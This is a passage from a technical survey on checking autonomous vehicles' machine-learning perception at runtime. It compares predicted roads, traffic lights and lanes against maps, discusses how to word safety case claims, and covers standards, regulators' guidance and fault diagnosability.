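- Can engineers define an operating region that is both safe and useful, in terms that are easier to assure than the machine learning component itself?
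- Can the system detect when it leaves this region, and can the recovery function then act on it?

A guard for "the predicted road agrees with the map" meets the definition, because ordinary software can calculate the overlap of two areas, but a guard for "the network has detected every pedestrian" does not, because recognising a violation would take a better pedestrian detector. A guard that meets the definition may still be too slow for the car to act in time. If it needs two seconds to reach a verdict, it is of little use for a pedestrian one second away.

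The recovery function can also cause harm. If the threshold for intervention is too low, the car will brake or stop when nothing is wrong, which can be dangerous in traffic. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend analysing the trade-off between false alarms and missed failures for the whole system, not just for the guard.

They keep machine learning out of the guards in their template because a guard needs higher assurance than the component it monitors. They also warn about common causes of failure, such as a sensor and its guard using the same data stream or both depending on GPS. The map check deliberately shares the detector's camera, so the warning applies to the map, the position estimate and the comparison software.

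Burton and colleagues proposed two runtime measures for their camera-based detector, both using information that the network does not use. *Plausibility checks* compare the network's output with earlier frames or with another sensor. An object detected in one frame should appear in the next ones until it leaves the field of view, and radar or lidar should pick up a reflection from the same place. Comparing frames helps mainly against intermittent errors, because a pedestrian whom the network misses in every frame causes no inconsistency between frames.

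Their other measure is *monitoring of assumptions*, in which the car compares the mix of objects it detects with the mix the developers expected. If the developers assumed an average of 20 pedestrians per kilometre in a city centre and the network reports two, the streets may be unusually empty or the network may be missing people. Burton and colleagues interpret such a discrepancy as a sign of either an error in the network or a setting it was not adequately trained for. The comparison takes time because one empty street is not enough to indicate a problem.

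The map check is a plausibility check that uses a map as the second source of information. In Bloomfield and colleagues' terms, it is a behaviour guard.

### Deriving the map check

Suppose the developers of the car in the running example claim that its network misses no more pedestrians than the safety requirement allows. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's procedure might produce the following entries.

| Element of the safety case | Event that would defeat it | Counter-evidence | Who or what can observe it |
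|---|---|---|---|
| The network met the requirement in tests | It misses more people on the road than in the tests | Missed pedestrians | People reviewing fleet recordings, days or weeks later |
| The test images represent the roads that the car uses | The car encounters conditions that the tests left out | Unusual light, surfaces or colours | The car, in every frame |
| The car runs the network that passed the tests | Somebody installs a different version | The version number | The car, at every start |
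| The camera and the network work as well as they did in the tests | Glare, a dirty lens or a shifted camera spoils the output | Errors in the network's output | The car, wherever it has the correct answer |

The last entry leads to the map check. The car has no correct answer to check its pedestrian detections against, but its map provides one for static features. The road is the most useful of these because it appears in almost every frame, whereas a traffic light appears only occasionally. While driving, the car can therefore observe errors in the road outline, which would be counter-evidence.

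The monitor compares the predicted road with the mapped one. The criterion could be the Dice coefficient, calculated without the pixels where a vehicle or tree may hide the road. The trigger could be a coefficient below a threshold for several frames in a row. Triggering on single frames would be impractical because, at ten frames per second, a false alarm rate of 2% per frame means one false alarm every five seconds on average.

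Engineers would set the threshold from values measured when the network works well. These values depend on the position estimate. In the data of von Rueden and colleagues, a threshold of 0.7 would have rejected the average correct outline until they corrected the positions. The monitor therefore needs a third result, besides "pass" and "alarm", for when the position is too uncertain for a check.

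The map check is now part of the safety case, so the engineers also ask what would defeat it. Roadworks may have changed the street since the survey. A position error may make a wrong prediction fit the map. Retraining the network may change which errors occur together, so the developers would have to measure the check's performance again. The engineers can therefore also monitor the survey date, the position uncertainty and the network version.

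The derivation also shows that the check bears directly on the claim that the camera and the network still work as they did in the tests. An alarm casts doubt on whether the test results apply at that moment, and a pass gives some reason to think they do, but neither settles whether the network has detected every pedestrian.

### Three ways to word the claim

Developers who install the map check will want to mention it in the safety case. They could write:

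> When the predicted road agrees with the map, perception is correct.

This claim is too strong. In the invented example, 590 of the frames that passed the check contained a missed pedestrian. One recording in which the network outlined the road perfectly but missed a child would refute it.

A cautious developer might write instead:

> The map check monitors the perception system and contributes to its safety.

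No event on the road could refute this sentence, because a check that caught only one miss in a million would still contribute something. If engineers cannot think of any evidence that would count against a claim, neither a monitor nor a reviewer can test it. Such a claim can still do harm, because a reader may take it as a reason to accept a worse detector.

Bloomfield and colleagues give examples of plausible claims with more content. One is that adding a GPS guard reduces false detections of traffic lights by 80%. Another is that a tracking system identifies 80% of the pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. Both could turn out to be wrong, and both have clear limits. The GPS guard claim, for example, covers only nonexistent traffic lights that the system reports, not real ones that it misses.

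A defensible claim for the map check, using the numbers from the invented example, could read:

> The map check applies on city streets surveyed within the past 30 days, in daylight and without snow, when the estimated position error is below half a metre. It is meant to detect errors in the road prediction caused by glare, a dirty lens or a shifted camera. In a test on 100,000 frames recorded under these conditions, it raised an alarm in 41% of the frames in which the network missed a pedestrian and in 2% of the other frames. It gives no useful warning of a missed pedestrian when the road prediction is correct. An error in the map or the estimated position can cause a false alarm or hide a real error. These figures apply only to the tested camera and version of the network.

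A reviewer can check every part of this claim. The error types show why the check might work, and they exclude causes that affect only pedestrians, such as unusual clothing. The conditions can serve as triggers, because the claim no longer covers the car if the survey is 31 days old or it starts to snow. The statement about the map and the position makes the dependence on them explicit, so somebody takes responsibility for keeping them accurate.

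The report should give the false alarm rate beside the coverage figure, because a monitor that raised an alarm in every frame would catch 100% of the misses. It should also give a confidence interval for coverage. For 410 alarms in 1,000 frames that contain a miss, the 95% interval runs from about 38% to 44% if the frames are independent. Successive frames from one drive are not independent, so the real interval is wider.

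Even if the car responded perfectly to every alarm, it would get no alarm in 59% of the frames where the detector missed a person. The developers could use the map check as one argument among several, but not to justify a detector that misses too many people.

### What standards and regulators require

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, is a standard for building and evaluating the safety case of a vehicle that drives without human supervision. The third edition came out in March 2023 and was still the latest in June 2026. It added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

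UL 4600 requires developers to include *safety performance indicators* in the safety case. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that the claim is false if the metric is on the wrong side of its threshold, but can also be false when the metric is on the right side. The number of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles fits this definition if the claim is that the rate stays below the threshold.

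The standard distinguishes *lagging* indicators, which count events such as collisions after they happen, from *leading* indicators, which point to a problem before anybody is hurt. Ratiu and colleagues give unexpected activations of a fail-safe as an example of a leading indicator. The standard does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone.

A single alarm from the map check would not count as a violation of the pedestrian claim, since most alarms occur in frames without a miss. The share of frames with an alarm across the fleet could be a leading indicator for a narrower claim, for example that this share stays below 2.5%. In the invented example, it is 2.39%. If misses whose cause also spoils the road prediction doubled, the share would rise to 2.78%, above the threshold. If misses with unrelated causes doubled instead, the network would miss just as many additional people,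 but the share would stay at 2.39%.

Ratiu and colleagues propose further indicators to find such gaps. One detects when an indicator for a high-level claim shows a violation but none of the indicators below it does. For the map check, this would happen if reviewers found missed pedestrians in recordings that had no alarm. Another detects when new violations arrive before engineers have finished analysing earlier ones, and a third detects when a violation recurs after engineers have responded to it. The group had not yet tried these indicators in practice.

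The standard leaves developers to decide what "safe" means for their vehicle and requires them to show that their safety case supports it, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. For perception, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that a draft of UL 4600 required developers to provide at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, but did not prescribe how to test for them. A claim about a map check follows the same principle if it gives both the check's detection rate and its false alarm rate.

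ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies even though no part has broken. ISO (2022) describes it as guidance on design, verification and validation, and on activities during operation. Its clause on the operation phase covers topics for observation and a process for evaluating and resolving issues, which is close to the cycle of triggers and impact assessments in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method. The first edition, from June 2022, was still current in July 2026. A separate ISO specification, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

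Aviation has more explicit guidance on monitoring the output of machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). EASA expects that developers will not always be able to explain a network's behaviour fully or show that its training meets every objective. Under objective SRM-01, developers must decide whether the remaining risk calls for an additional layer of protection. If it does, they must provide that layer under SRM-02.

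Developers can monitor the network's output and, if necessary, disable the system and switch to a conventional backup, or they can let the user switch the function off. EASA adds that developers may have to show that the protection is sufficiently independent of the network, and that they cannot use it to make up for an incomplete safety assessment. After deployment, they should continue to assess safety from operational data, including trends that could reduce the safety margin before an accident happens.

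Issue 02, which appeared in March 2024 (EASA, 2026), is guidance and not yet binding regulation. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to Level 3, "advanced automation", where the user may be remote or absent. If no user is present to switch off a faulty function, the system has to detect the fault and either respond by itself or alert somebody elsewhere.

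## Checking predicted static features against a map and a position

To check a network's output against a street map, engineers have to put both into the same image. The network labels pixels in a photograph taken from behind the windscreen, whereas the map stores roads as lines between coordinates. Von Rueden and colleagues worked out a full procedure for the check in 2021. Newer networks and maps are better than the ones they used, but the difficulties they had, especially with the car's position, recur in checks of aerial images, traffic lights and lanes.

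### From the camera image to the overlay

The procedure has six steps:

1. A neural network segments the front camera's image into classes such as road, car, pavement and vegetation.
2. The software transforms this labelled image into a bird's-eye view, so that it has the same perspective as a map.
3. It reads the car's latitude, longitude and heading, and fetches the surrounding roads from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain.
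4. It draws these roads as an image, rotates the image to the car's heading and cuts out the area that the camera could see.
5. It lays the two images over each other and leaves out pixels that the network assigned to vehicles, vegetation and other things that may hide the road.
6. It marks the remaining disagreements. These are either *false road*, where the network predicts road and the map has none, or *missed road*, where the map has road and the network predicts something else.

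The procedure uses only the network's output, so it works with any segmentation network.

The bird's-eye view is accurate close to the car and poor far away. On flat ground, the pixel row that lies v rows below the horizon shows the road at distance

d = f·h / v

where h is the camera's height and f its focal length in pixels. With a height of 1.4 metres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one row covers about 7 centimetres of road at a distance of 10 metres, but about 1.8 metres at 50 metres. If the network misplaces the mouth of a distant side street by two rows, the street moves by more than three metres in the bird's-eye view. Hills cause further errors because the formula assumes flat ground, and so does braking, which tips the camera forward.

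### What the three overlap scores reveal

Let A be the area that the network labels as road, and let B be the mapped road area without the hidden pixels. The sign ∩ stands for the overlap of two areas, and vertical bars stand for the number of pixels. Von Rueden and colleagues use three scores:

- *Intersection over segmentation* (IoS) is |A ∩ B| / |A|, the share of the predicted road that is also on the map. A low value points to false road.
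- *Intersection over map* (IoM) is |A ∩ B| / |B|, the share of the visible mapped road that the network found. A low value points to missed road.
- The Dice coefficient, in this notation 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), falls with either error.

Suppose the network misses a side road. It labels 7,000 pixels as road. The map has 10,000 road pixels, but parked cars hide 1,000 of them, which leaves 9,000. The predicted and mapped roads have 6,650 pixels in common. The scores are

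IoS = 6,650 / 7,000 = 0.95

IoM = 6,650 / 9,000 ≈ 0.74

Dice = 13,300 / 16,000 ≈ 0.83

Nearly all of the predicted road is on the map, but about a quarter of the visible mapped road is missing from the prediction. The network therefore probably missed a road rather than predicting one that is not there. Without the correction for parked cars, the IoM would be 0.67, because the check would penalize the prediction for omitting road that the cars hid from the camera.

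Real errors can be harder to spot. In one scene from the 2021 tests, the network labelled a parking area as road, which gave an IoS of 0.88 and an IoM of 0.97. In another, it missed a junction on the right, which gave scores of 0.94 and 0.90. The Dice coefficient is about 0.92 in both scenes, so it does not distinguish the two errors. It also stays high when a whole junction is missing, because a junction covers few pixels. However, a car that has missed a junction will not plan for traffic from that side.

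Leaving out hidden pixels also means the check can miss errors, because the software uses the labels of the network it is checking to decide which pixels are hidden. If the network in the invented example labels the missing side road as vegetation, the software drops those 2,350 pixels from the comparison. The IoM then rises to 1 and the Dice coefficient to 0.97. The check also misses a person on the road whom the network labels as road, since those pixels agree with the map and slightly raise the overlap.

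An error in the car's position lowers the scores even when the prediction is right. On a straight road seven metres wide, a sideways error of two metres leaves an overlap of five metres, so all three scores fall to about 0.71. This is lower than the Dice coefficient of 0.83 for the missed side road. An error in the heading mainly affects distant parts of the scene. Two degrees shift an object 50 metres away by about 1.7 metres. *D2HDMap* (2026), which describes a network that predicts lane maps with the help of existing map data, treats such errors as inevitable. Its training procedure therefore adds random shifts and rotations to the car's position.

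### The Cityscapes experiment

Von Rueden's group tested the method on Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes with hand-labelled pixels. They began with 3,475 scenes and removed those with areas that cars and pedestrians share equally, because such areas count as neither road nor non-road.

To correct the inaccurate satellite positions, a program searched for a better position for each scene. It laid a grid of candidate positions along and across every road within a few metres of the recorded position. At each candidate, it pointed the car in the direction of the road and calculated the Dice coefficient between the map and the hand-labelled road. It then repeated the search on a finer grid around the best candidate. The search raised the average coefficient from 0.50 to 0.88 and reduced the spread from ±0.28 to ±0.11.

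Some scenes still fitted poorly, partly because OpenStreetMap often lacks the exact width and curvature of a road. Von Rueden, Wirtz and colleagues had already met this problem in an earlier version of the work, *Towards Map-Based Validation of Semantic Segmentation Masks* (2020), for which they corrected the positions by hand. There, a bend missing from the map made a prediction look worse than it was. For the 2021 results, they kept only the better-fitting half of the scenes, at most about 1,740, in which the coefficient for the hand-labelled road was above 0.91.

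In these scenes, the network's predictions mostly scored around 0.95, with some clear lower outliers. The program flagged every prediction with a Dice coefficient under a threshold, and used the IoS and IoM to decide whether it contained false road or missed road. The researchers then compared the marked pixels with the network's true errors. *Precision* is the share of marked pixels that were real errors, and *recall* is the share of real error pixels that the program marked. Both rose as the researchers lowered the threshold, and both were higher for larger errors. In six hand-picked examples, the marked regions largely matched the true error regions.

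The rise in recall is odd, because a lower threshold flags fewer scenes and so cannot increase the share of all errors that the check finds. The researchers must have calculated recall within the flagged scenes only, so it measures how well the check outlines an error in a scene it has already flagged. A safety case would need the number of faulty scenes that the check failed to flag.

The test was also easier than a real drive, because the program corrected the positions using hand-labelled roads, which no car has while driving. A car could run the same search with the predicted road instead, but the search would adjust the position to fit the network's mistakes. If the network predicted the whole road two metres too far to the right, the search would shift the car's estimated position by two metres, and the predicted road would match the map perfectly.

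Removing the poorly fitting scenes made the false alarm rate look lower than it would be on the road. The scene with the missed junction had a Dice coefficient of about 0.92. With the poorly fitting scenes included, half of the hand-labelled roads scored no higher than 0.91, even at corrected positions. A threshold that flagged the missed junction would therefore also have flagged at least half of these correct roads. Developers could label recordings from every street in advance and allow the check only where the map fits, but they would have to repeat this work whenever a street changed.

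Von Rueden and colleagues recommend more precise positions and *high-definition maps*, which record details such as individual lanes. They note that cars can already locate themselves to within a few centimetres using landmarks. They also suggest using the check to search unlabelled recordings for likely errors, including recordings from regions that the training data did not cover. Their results support this use better than live monitoring, because a false alarm then takes some of a reviewer's time instead of making a car brake.

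### Matching an aerial image to the map

*A Concept for Increasing Trustworthiness in Deep Learning Perception for UAS* (Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes a similar check for unmanned aircraft but deals with position errors differently. A segmentation network labels streets, buildings and other fixed features in images from a drone's downward-facing camera, and a planning module uses the labels to choose a flight path with little risk to people and property. The concept also covers moving objects, but it scores them by a different method.

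Satellite positions can be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the software takes a piece of the map around the reported position, slightly larger than the labelled image, and slides the image across it. It calculates their similarity at each offset and takes the best match as the drone's true position. This technique, called *template matching*, uses no deep learning here, so the monitor does not depend on a second network.

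The similarity value from this search cannot serve as the verdict. It has meaning only in comparison with the values at other offsets, and a single number does not show which building or street is wrong. The software therefore goes on to calculate a plausibility for every pixel. For each class c, such as "building", the formula is

Plausibility = (S XNOR M) × W

S is 1 where the network labels a pixel as class c and 0 elsewhere, and M is defined the same way for the map. XNOR gives 1 where S and M are equal and 0 where they differ. The weight W falls from 1 at the centre of an object to 0 near its outline, because segmentation networks often misplace boundaries.

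If both the network and the map show a building, a pixel in the middle of the roof gets a plausibility of 1, a pixel partway to the edge might get 0.5, and a pixel at the edge gets 0. A pixel in the middle of the roof also gets 0 if the network labels it as a street. A planner that treats 0 as "probably wrong" would therefore misjudge the outline of every correctly labelled building. It would need the weights as well as the plausibility to distinguish weak evidence from a contradiction.

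The formula also makes no exception for map features that are hidden from view. If a tree covers a street and the network correctly labels the tree, those pixels disagree with the map and get a plausibility of 0. However, scoring each pixel instead of the whole image lets the planner continue to use the parts of the scene that agree with the map.

Template matching has the same weakness as correcting a car's position with the predicted road. If the network shifts the whole scene by three metres, the best match shifts with it and the error goes undetected. This is probably less of a problem from the air, where one image may contain many buildings and streets. A mistake in one of them has little effect on the best match and should still show up as a local disagreement with the map.

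*Vision-based Self-Localization for UAVs using Semantic Features and OpenStreetMap* (Schmidt, Rüter and colleagues, 2025) supports the matching step. Its method located a drone by matching features from the drone's images to the map. It was about as accurate as satellite navigation, even where the map was partly wrong and the segmentation network was not the best available. That accuracy is enough to replace a jammed satellite receiver, but it may not be enough for comparing single pixels, because a match that is off by a metre or two would produce disagreements along every kerb and wall.

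Schmidt and colleagues leave evaluation of the plausibility score itself to future work, and they name its predetermined weights as a weakness. They also assume that suppliers will be able to certify high-quality map data for aviation, citing a certified elevation model as a precedent. But a certified map can still go out of date because, as they point out, heavy rain can change a river's outline and buildings are reconstructed.

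### Traffic lights and signs

A traffic light is too small for overlap scores, so engineers treat it as a point. They store its position and height in the map and calculate where it should appear in the image. If a light is x metres to the right of the camera, y metres above it and z metres ahead, it should appear f·x/z pixels to the right of the image centre and f·y/z pixels above it, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. *TLD-READY* (2024) reports that Apollo, the open-source driving system, projects mapped lights into the image this way, but that few datasets include the mounting heights the calculation requires.

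Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues tested such a system on five recorded drives along an avenue in Vitória, Brazil (*Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars*, 2019). At several points, separate sets of lights control the lanes that turn left and the lanes that go straight on, and both sets are usually in the camera's view. The researchers' map contains only the lights that apply to the car's route.

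Once the car is within 100 metres of these lights, the software places a sphere with a radius of 1.5 metres around each mapped position and projects it into the image. It discards every detection whose centre lies outside all of the spheres. It then chooses the remaining detection closest to a mapped light and reports that detection's colour. If none remain, it reports the light as "off", and the car slows down and, if necessary, stops, as it would for a red light.

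The spheres allow for errors in the car's position. Localization on this car was accurate to 0.28 metres lengthways and 0.14 metres sideways, well within the limit. Heading errors matter more at long range. An error of one degree shifts the calculated position of a light 100 metres away by about 1.7 metres, so the filter would discard a correct detection. At 50 metres, the shift is less than 0.9 metres and the detection would pass.

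Because the map removes most of the false detections, Possatti and colleagues could use a more sensitive detector. They lowered its confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.2. On images from Vitória, the detector then found 62% of the lights instead of 57%, while the share of its detections that were correct fell from 70% to 61%. The complete system recognised lights from farther away, first identifying them correctly at an average distance of about 93 metres instead of 84. They did not run the system without the map, so their results do not show how many errors the map prevented.

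On the longest drive, the light for the car's route was red or yellow in 1,025 frames. The system, which treats yellow as red, reported red in 966 of them, "off" in 37, no light in 10 and green in 12. The false greens were brief and occurred at a long distance, but they are the most dangerous kind of error because they could send the car into a busy junction. A map of the lights' positions offers little protection against them, since it does not include the colour a light is showing.

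In *aUToLights*, Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023) measured the map's contribution separately. They tested three versions of a system for the University of Toronto's self-driving car on about 10,000 images from two test sites. Each class in their test combines a traffic light's type with its current signal.

| Version | Average position error | Correct class | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
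| Detector alone | 1.19 m | 92.8% | 109 |
| Detector and map | 0.39 m | 92.8% | 57 |
| Detector, map and tracking | 0.39 m | 96.0% | 54 |

The map reduced the position error by two thirds, but classification improved only when Wu and colleagues added tracking. Tracking combines detections over time and uses the fixed order in which traffic lights change. For each possible signal, the tracker multiplies the probability that the signal follows the previous one by a measure of how well it fits the current image.

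Suppose the tracker assigns a probability of 1 to a light having been green. The probability that the light stays green until the next frame is 0.98, and the probability that it jumps straight to red is 0.0001. The detector now rates the light as 90% likely to be red and 10% likely to be green. Multiplying each transition probability by the detector's rating gives 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 for green and 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 for red, so the tracker still reports green. With these numbers, it would switch to red after five such frames in a row. The rule suppresses brief misreadings, but it also delays a correct reading if a lorry hid the yellow phase.

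The Vitória and Toronto systems respond differently when the map contains a light and the detector finds none. The Vitória car prepares to stop, which is safer if the detector has missed a real light, but it will also stop where workers have removed the light. The Toronto system doesn't add a mapped light to its list of tracked lights if the detector never finds it. It therefore handles removed lights correctly, but raises no alarm if the detector misses a real light throughout the approach. Which response is better depends on whether the map or the detector is wrong more often, and on whether the car can tell the two cases apart.

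Wu and colleagues also track lights that are missing from the map. They estimate the distance of such a light from its apparent size, because traffic lights come in standard sizes, and accept it after two successive detections. Other systems use the map to limit where the detector searches. This reduces computing time, but the detector cannot find a new light elsewhere. It also makes agreement with the map less informative, because the map determines where a detection can occur.

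Neither experiment provides a measurement to support the 80% in Bloomfield and colleagues' example claim about a GPS guard. How many false detections a map can remove depends on where they occur. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026), which simulates the detection of traffic signs, spreads them evenly over the area in front of the car. This area is

½ · r² · θ

where r is the range of the sensor and θ its field of view in radians. For a range of 50 metres and a field of view of 60 degrees, the area is about 1,300 square metres. Suppose the map contains three signs in this area and the filter accepts detections within two metres of any of them. The accepted area is 3 × π × 2², or about 38 square metres, so the filter would remove about 97% of the false detections.

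False detections are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The simulation paper lists poles, billboards and parts of buildings as common causes, and many of these stand near real signs along the road. If a third of the false detections occurred within two metres of a mapped sign, the filter could remove at most two thirds of them. Developers who want to claim an 80% reduction would therefore have to count false detections with and without the filter on the streets where they intend to use it.

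### Lane maps and what they add

Since 2021, many researchers have moved from labelling camera pixels to *online mapping*, in which a network draws lane lines, road edges and crossings directly in the bird's-eye view while the car drives. A monitor could compare these lines with those on a high-definition map and report the distance between them in metres. A limit on this distance is easier to justify than one on a Dice coefficient. For example, a car two metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.75 metres of free space on each side, so a one-metre error in a lane line is larger than that space.

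Another check counts junctions instead of measuring their area. *InterLoc* (2025) describes a method that detects junctions in laser-scanner data and automatically evaluates the results against OpenStreetMap. It matches each detected junction to the nearest one on the map and counts the detection as correct if the mapped junction lies within a set zone around the detected one. A mapped junction within the scanner's relevant range counts as a miss if it has no matching detection. Under this rule, the missed junction in the Cityscapes scene, which barely changed the Dice coefficient, would count as one full miss. *InterLoc* uses the comparison to evaluate a detector, but a car could apply the same rule while driving if its position estimate were accurate enough.

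Some monitors of lane prediction need no map during the drive. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies whether the internal activity of an online mapping network can reveal frames with large errors in lane geometry. One of its monitors combines bird's-eye-view features with features from seven cameras. The camera features come from the lower part of each image, where most of the road appears. The paper presents this as the first monitor of its kind to work frame by frame on an unmodified network. Such a monitor could cover roads without a reliable map, but unlike a map, it draws its evidence from the network it is checking.

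Engineers also compare camera images with maps for other purposes. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) calculates the car's distance from the lane line twice, once from the camera image and once from the map and the satellite position. If the two distances differ, the method flags a possible manipulation of the satellite signal. In *change detection*, software compares the map with the scene to find outdated map entries. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) notes that one vehicle's view of a street is often too limited for this and can lead to false reports of changes. Engineers can thus attribute a disagreement to the network, the position or the map, depending on which of them they have decided to trust.

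Much of the recent work uses the map to improve the prediction. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a network that combines a coarse navigation map with sensor data to fill in parts of the road that are far away or out of sight. This may well make the car safer, but it weakens the map check. If the network has taken a side road from the map, its agreement with that map does not show that the camera saw the road. To keep the check, engineers would have to test an output that the map has not influenced, or compare the result with a separate map.

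A network can also learn a map without receiving one as an input. *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping* (2026) distinguishes between networks that overfit to the locations in their training data and networks that overfit to certain road shapes. A network that has memorised a location may draw the right lanes there even when glare spoils the image. The map check would then pass, although a pedestrian detector using the same camera might detect very little. Developers should therefore test the check on streets absent from the training data as well as on familiar ones.

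The map may itself depend on the network. *RTMap* (2025) proposes keeping a shared map up to date by combining cars' observations from repeated drives. But if every car uses the same network, and that network consistently mistakes a certain kind of parking bay for road, the error could enter the map, and the prediction and the map would then agree.

Such errors are hard to find in the map because a high-definition map has no ground truth except the street itself, as *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) points out. Developers usually compare the map with dense laser scans or other precise survey data. The paper instead proposes checking the map against a set of constraints, which requires no reference data. This can reveal contradictions within the map, but a consistent map can still show a parking bay as a road. Developers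 who let their cars update the map would therefore need some survey data that does not come from the network under test.

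## Finding the cause of a disagreement and responding to it

A network error, a wrong position estimate, an outdated map or a blocked view can each make the predicted road differ from the map. The right response depends on the cause. If the map is out of date, the car should rely on its camera, but if glare has spoiled the prediction, relying on the camera could be dangerous.

### Observations that separate the explanations

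A single frame is rarely enough to tell the causes apart, but each tends to leave a different pattern.

| Explanation | As the car moves | Shape of the mismatch | Other sensors on the car | Other cars at the same place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong perception | Flickers, or stays at the same pixels | Irregular patches | Contradict the camera | Usually report nothing |
| Wrong position | Travels with the car | The whole overlay is shifted or turned | Agree with the camera | Usually report nothing |
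| Outdated map | Stays at one place on the street | Limited to one stretch of road | Agree with the camera | Report the same mismatch |
| Blocked view | Changes with the viewing angle | Lies behind an object | Detect the object | Report nothing once the object has gone |

The software can test for a position error by sliding the map across the prediction. If one small shift removes most of the mismatch, the position is the likely cause. This test works poorly along a straight road, where moving the map forwards or backwards changes nothing. A five-metre error in that direction shows up only at the next junction, where the network appears to miss a side road and predict a false one five metres away. To check that the network hasn't displaced the whole road, the car also needs another sensor, such as a laser scanner, that can measure the distance to the kerbs without using the map.

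Reports from other cars are most useful for recognising changes in the street. They are not proof, because cars with the same network can make the same errors, and satellite interference can shift the estimated position of every car in the area.

### A lane closed by roadworks

Suppose a one-way street has two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, and the map shows both. Workers have closed the right-hand lane with a row of barriers and dug up its surface, so the network correctly labels only the left lane as road. All of the predicted road is on the map, but half of the mapped road is missing from the prediction, so the check reports missed road.

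A position error alone cannot explain the mismatch, because however far the map is shifted sideways, a 3.5-metre strip can cover at most half of a seven-metre road. As the car approaches, the mismatch stays at the same map coordinates, which is evidence against dirt on the lens. The laser scanner detects a row of objects exactly where the predicted road ends, and its position on the roof lets it measure broken ground beyond them, so a network error or a blocked view is unlikely. Two cars reported the same mismatch earlier that morning, but none did the day before. The map is almost certainly out of date.

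The car can act before reaching this conclusion. The camera, the scanner and the map all show the left lane as road, so moving into it slowly is reasonable under any of the four explanations. The decision is harder if the workers have routed traffic into a lane that the map reserves for oncoming cars. If the map is out of date, the car should follow the cones, but if the network has misread the scene, following them could cause a head-on collision.

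The check would probably have missed the closure if the workers had left the asphalt intact, because the network would have labelled the closed lane as road, as the map did. The car would then have had to detect the barriers as obstacles.

### How redundancy limits fault identification

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) calculates how many faulty modules a system can identify. It adapts a 1960s method for groups of computer processors. Each module is a node in a graph, and an arrow from one module to another means that the first tests the second. A working module always gives the right verdict, while a faulty one may give either verdict. A system is *t-diagnosable* if the test results always identify every faulty module when at most t are faulty.

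For n modules, this requires

n ≥ 2t + 1

and at least t other modules must test each module. A further condition rules out large groups that test too few modules outside the group.

With only two sources, the predicted road and the map placed at the estimated position, t is 0. A mismatch reveals a fault but not which source has it. If a laser scanner also measures the road edges and the software compares all three sources with one another, t rises to 1. If the camera's prediction then disagrees with both of the others, the camera is at fault, as long as only one source is faulty. If the map disagrees with both of the others, the software still needs another test to tell whether the map is outdated or the estimated position is wrong.

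The paper's small example has five modules, A to E, in a ring. A tests B, B tests C, and so on until E tests A. Suppose that only E's test of A fails. If at most one module is faulty, it must be A, because a fault in E would have made D's test of E fail. But if two modules may be faulty, B could be faulty as well, because a faulty A can't be relied on to detect a fault in B. The ring can therefore identify the faulty modules only if there is at most one.

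Antonante and colleagues then analyse a localization system with 11 modules, which process data from a satellite receiver, a map, a laser scanner, cameras and motion sensors. The system can check the satellite receiver against the map, for example by detecting that the reported position lies in water. With 11 modules, it could in principle identify five faults at once, but its tests guarantee that it can identify only one. This limit is serious in a city centre, where tall buildings can disturb the satellite position while a crowd distorts the motion estimate from the cameras.

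Tests across time increase the number of faults that can be identified. In one example, three snapshots of the fastest modules are taken within 0.02 seconds. Each snapshot alone is enough to identify one fault, and together they are enough to identify three. However, a module that is faulty in all three snapshots counts as three faults, so one such module is enough to reach the limit.

The limit also depends on how reliable the tests are. Antonante and colleagues (2022) applied 18 tests to obstacle detection in Apollo, most of which compared two sensors or a sensor and the fused result. If a test always fails when one or both outputs are wrong, the system can identify up to five faults. If a test may pass when both outputs are wrong, the system can identify up to three. If a test may pass whenever anything is wrong, the system is not guaranteed to identify even one.

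The group tested several algorithms on simulated scenes. The most accurate one weighed the test results by probability and classified 93.3% of the possible faults correctly, but it found only about two thirds of the actual faults. It was right 77% of the time about whether any fault was present, while a rule that raised an alarm whenever any test failed was right 89% of the time. The probabilistic method sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A car could therefore use the simple rule to decide when to be cautious and the probabilistic method to look for the cause.

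The software should keep an alarm active until it has positive evidence that the cause has gone, because an alarm can stop while the problem remains. In another simulation, a deer crossed the road and the camera missed it. The radar detected the deer, and the disagreement raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The laser scanner had missed the deer too, so the two remaining sensors agreed and the alarm stopped while the deer was still on the road.

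### Which faults explain the violation

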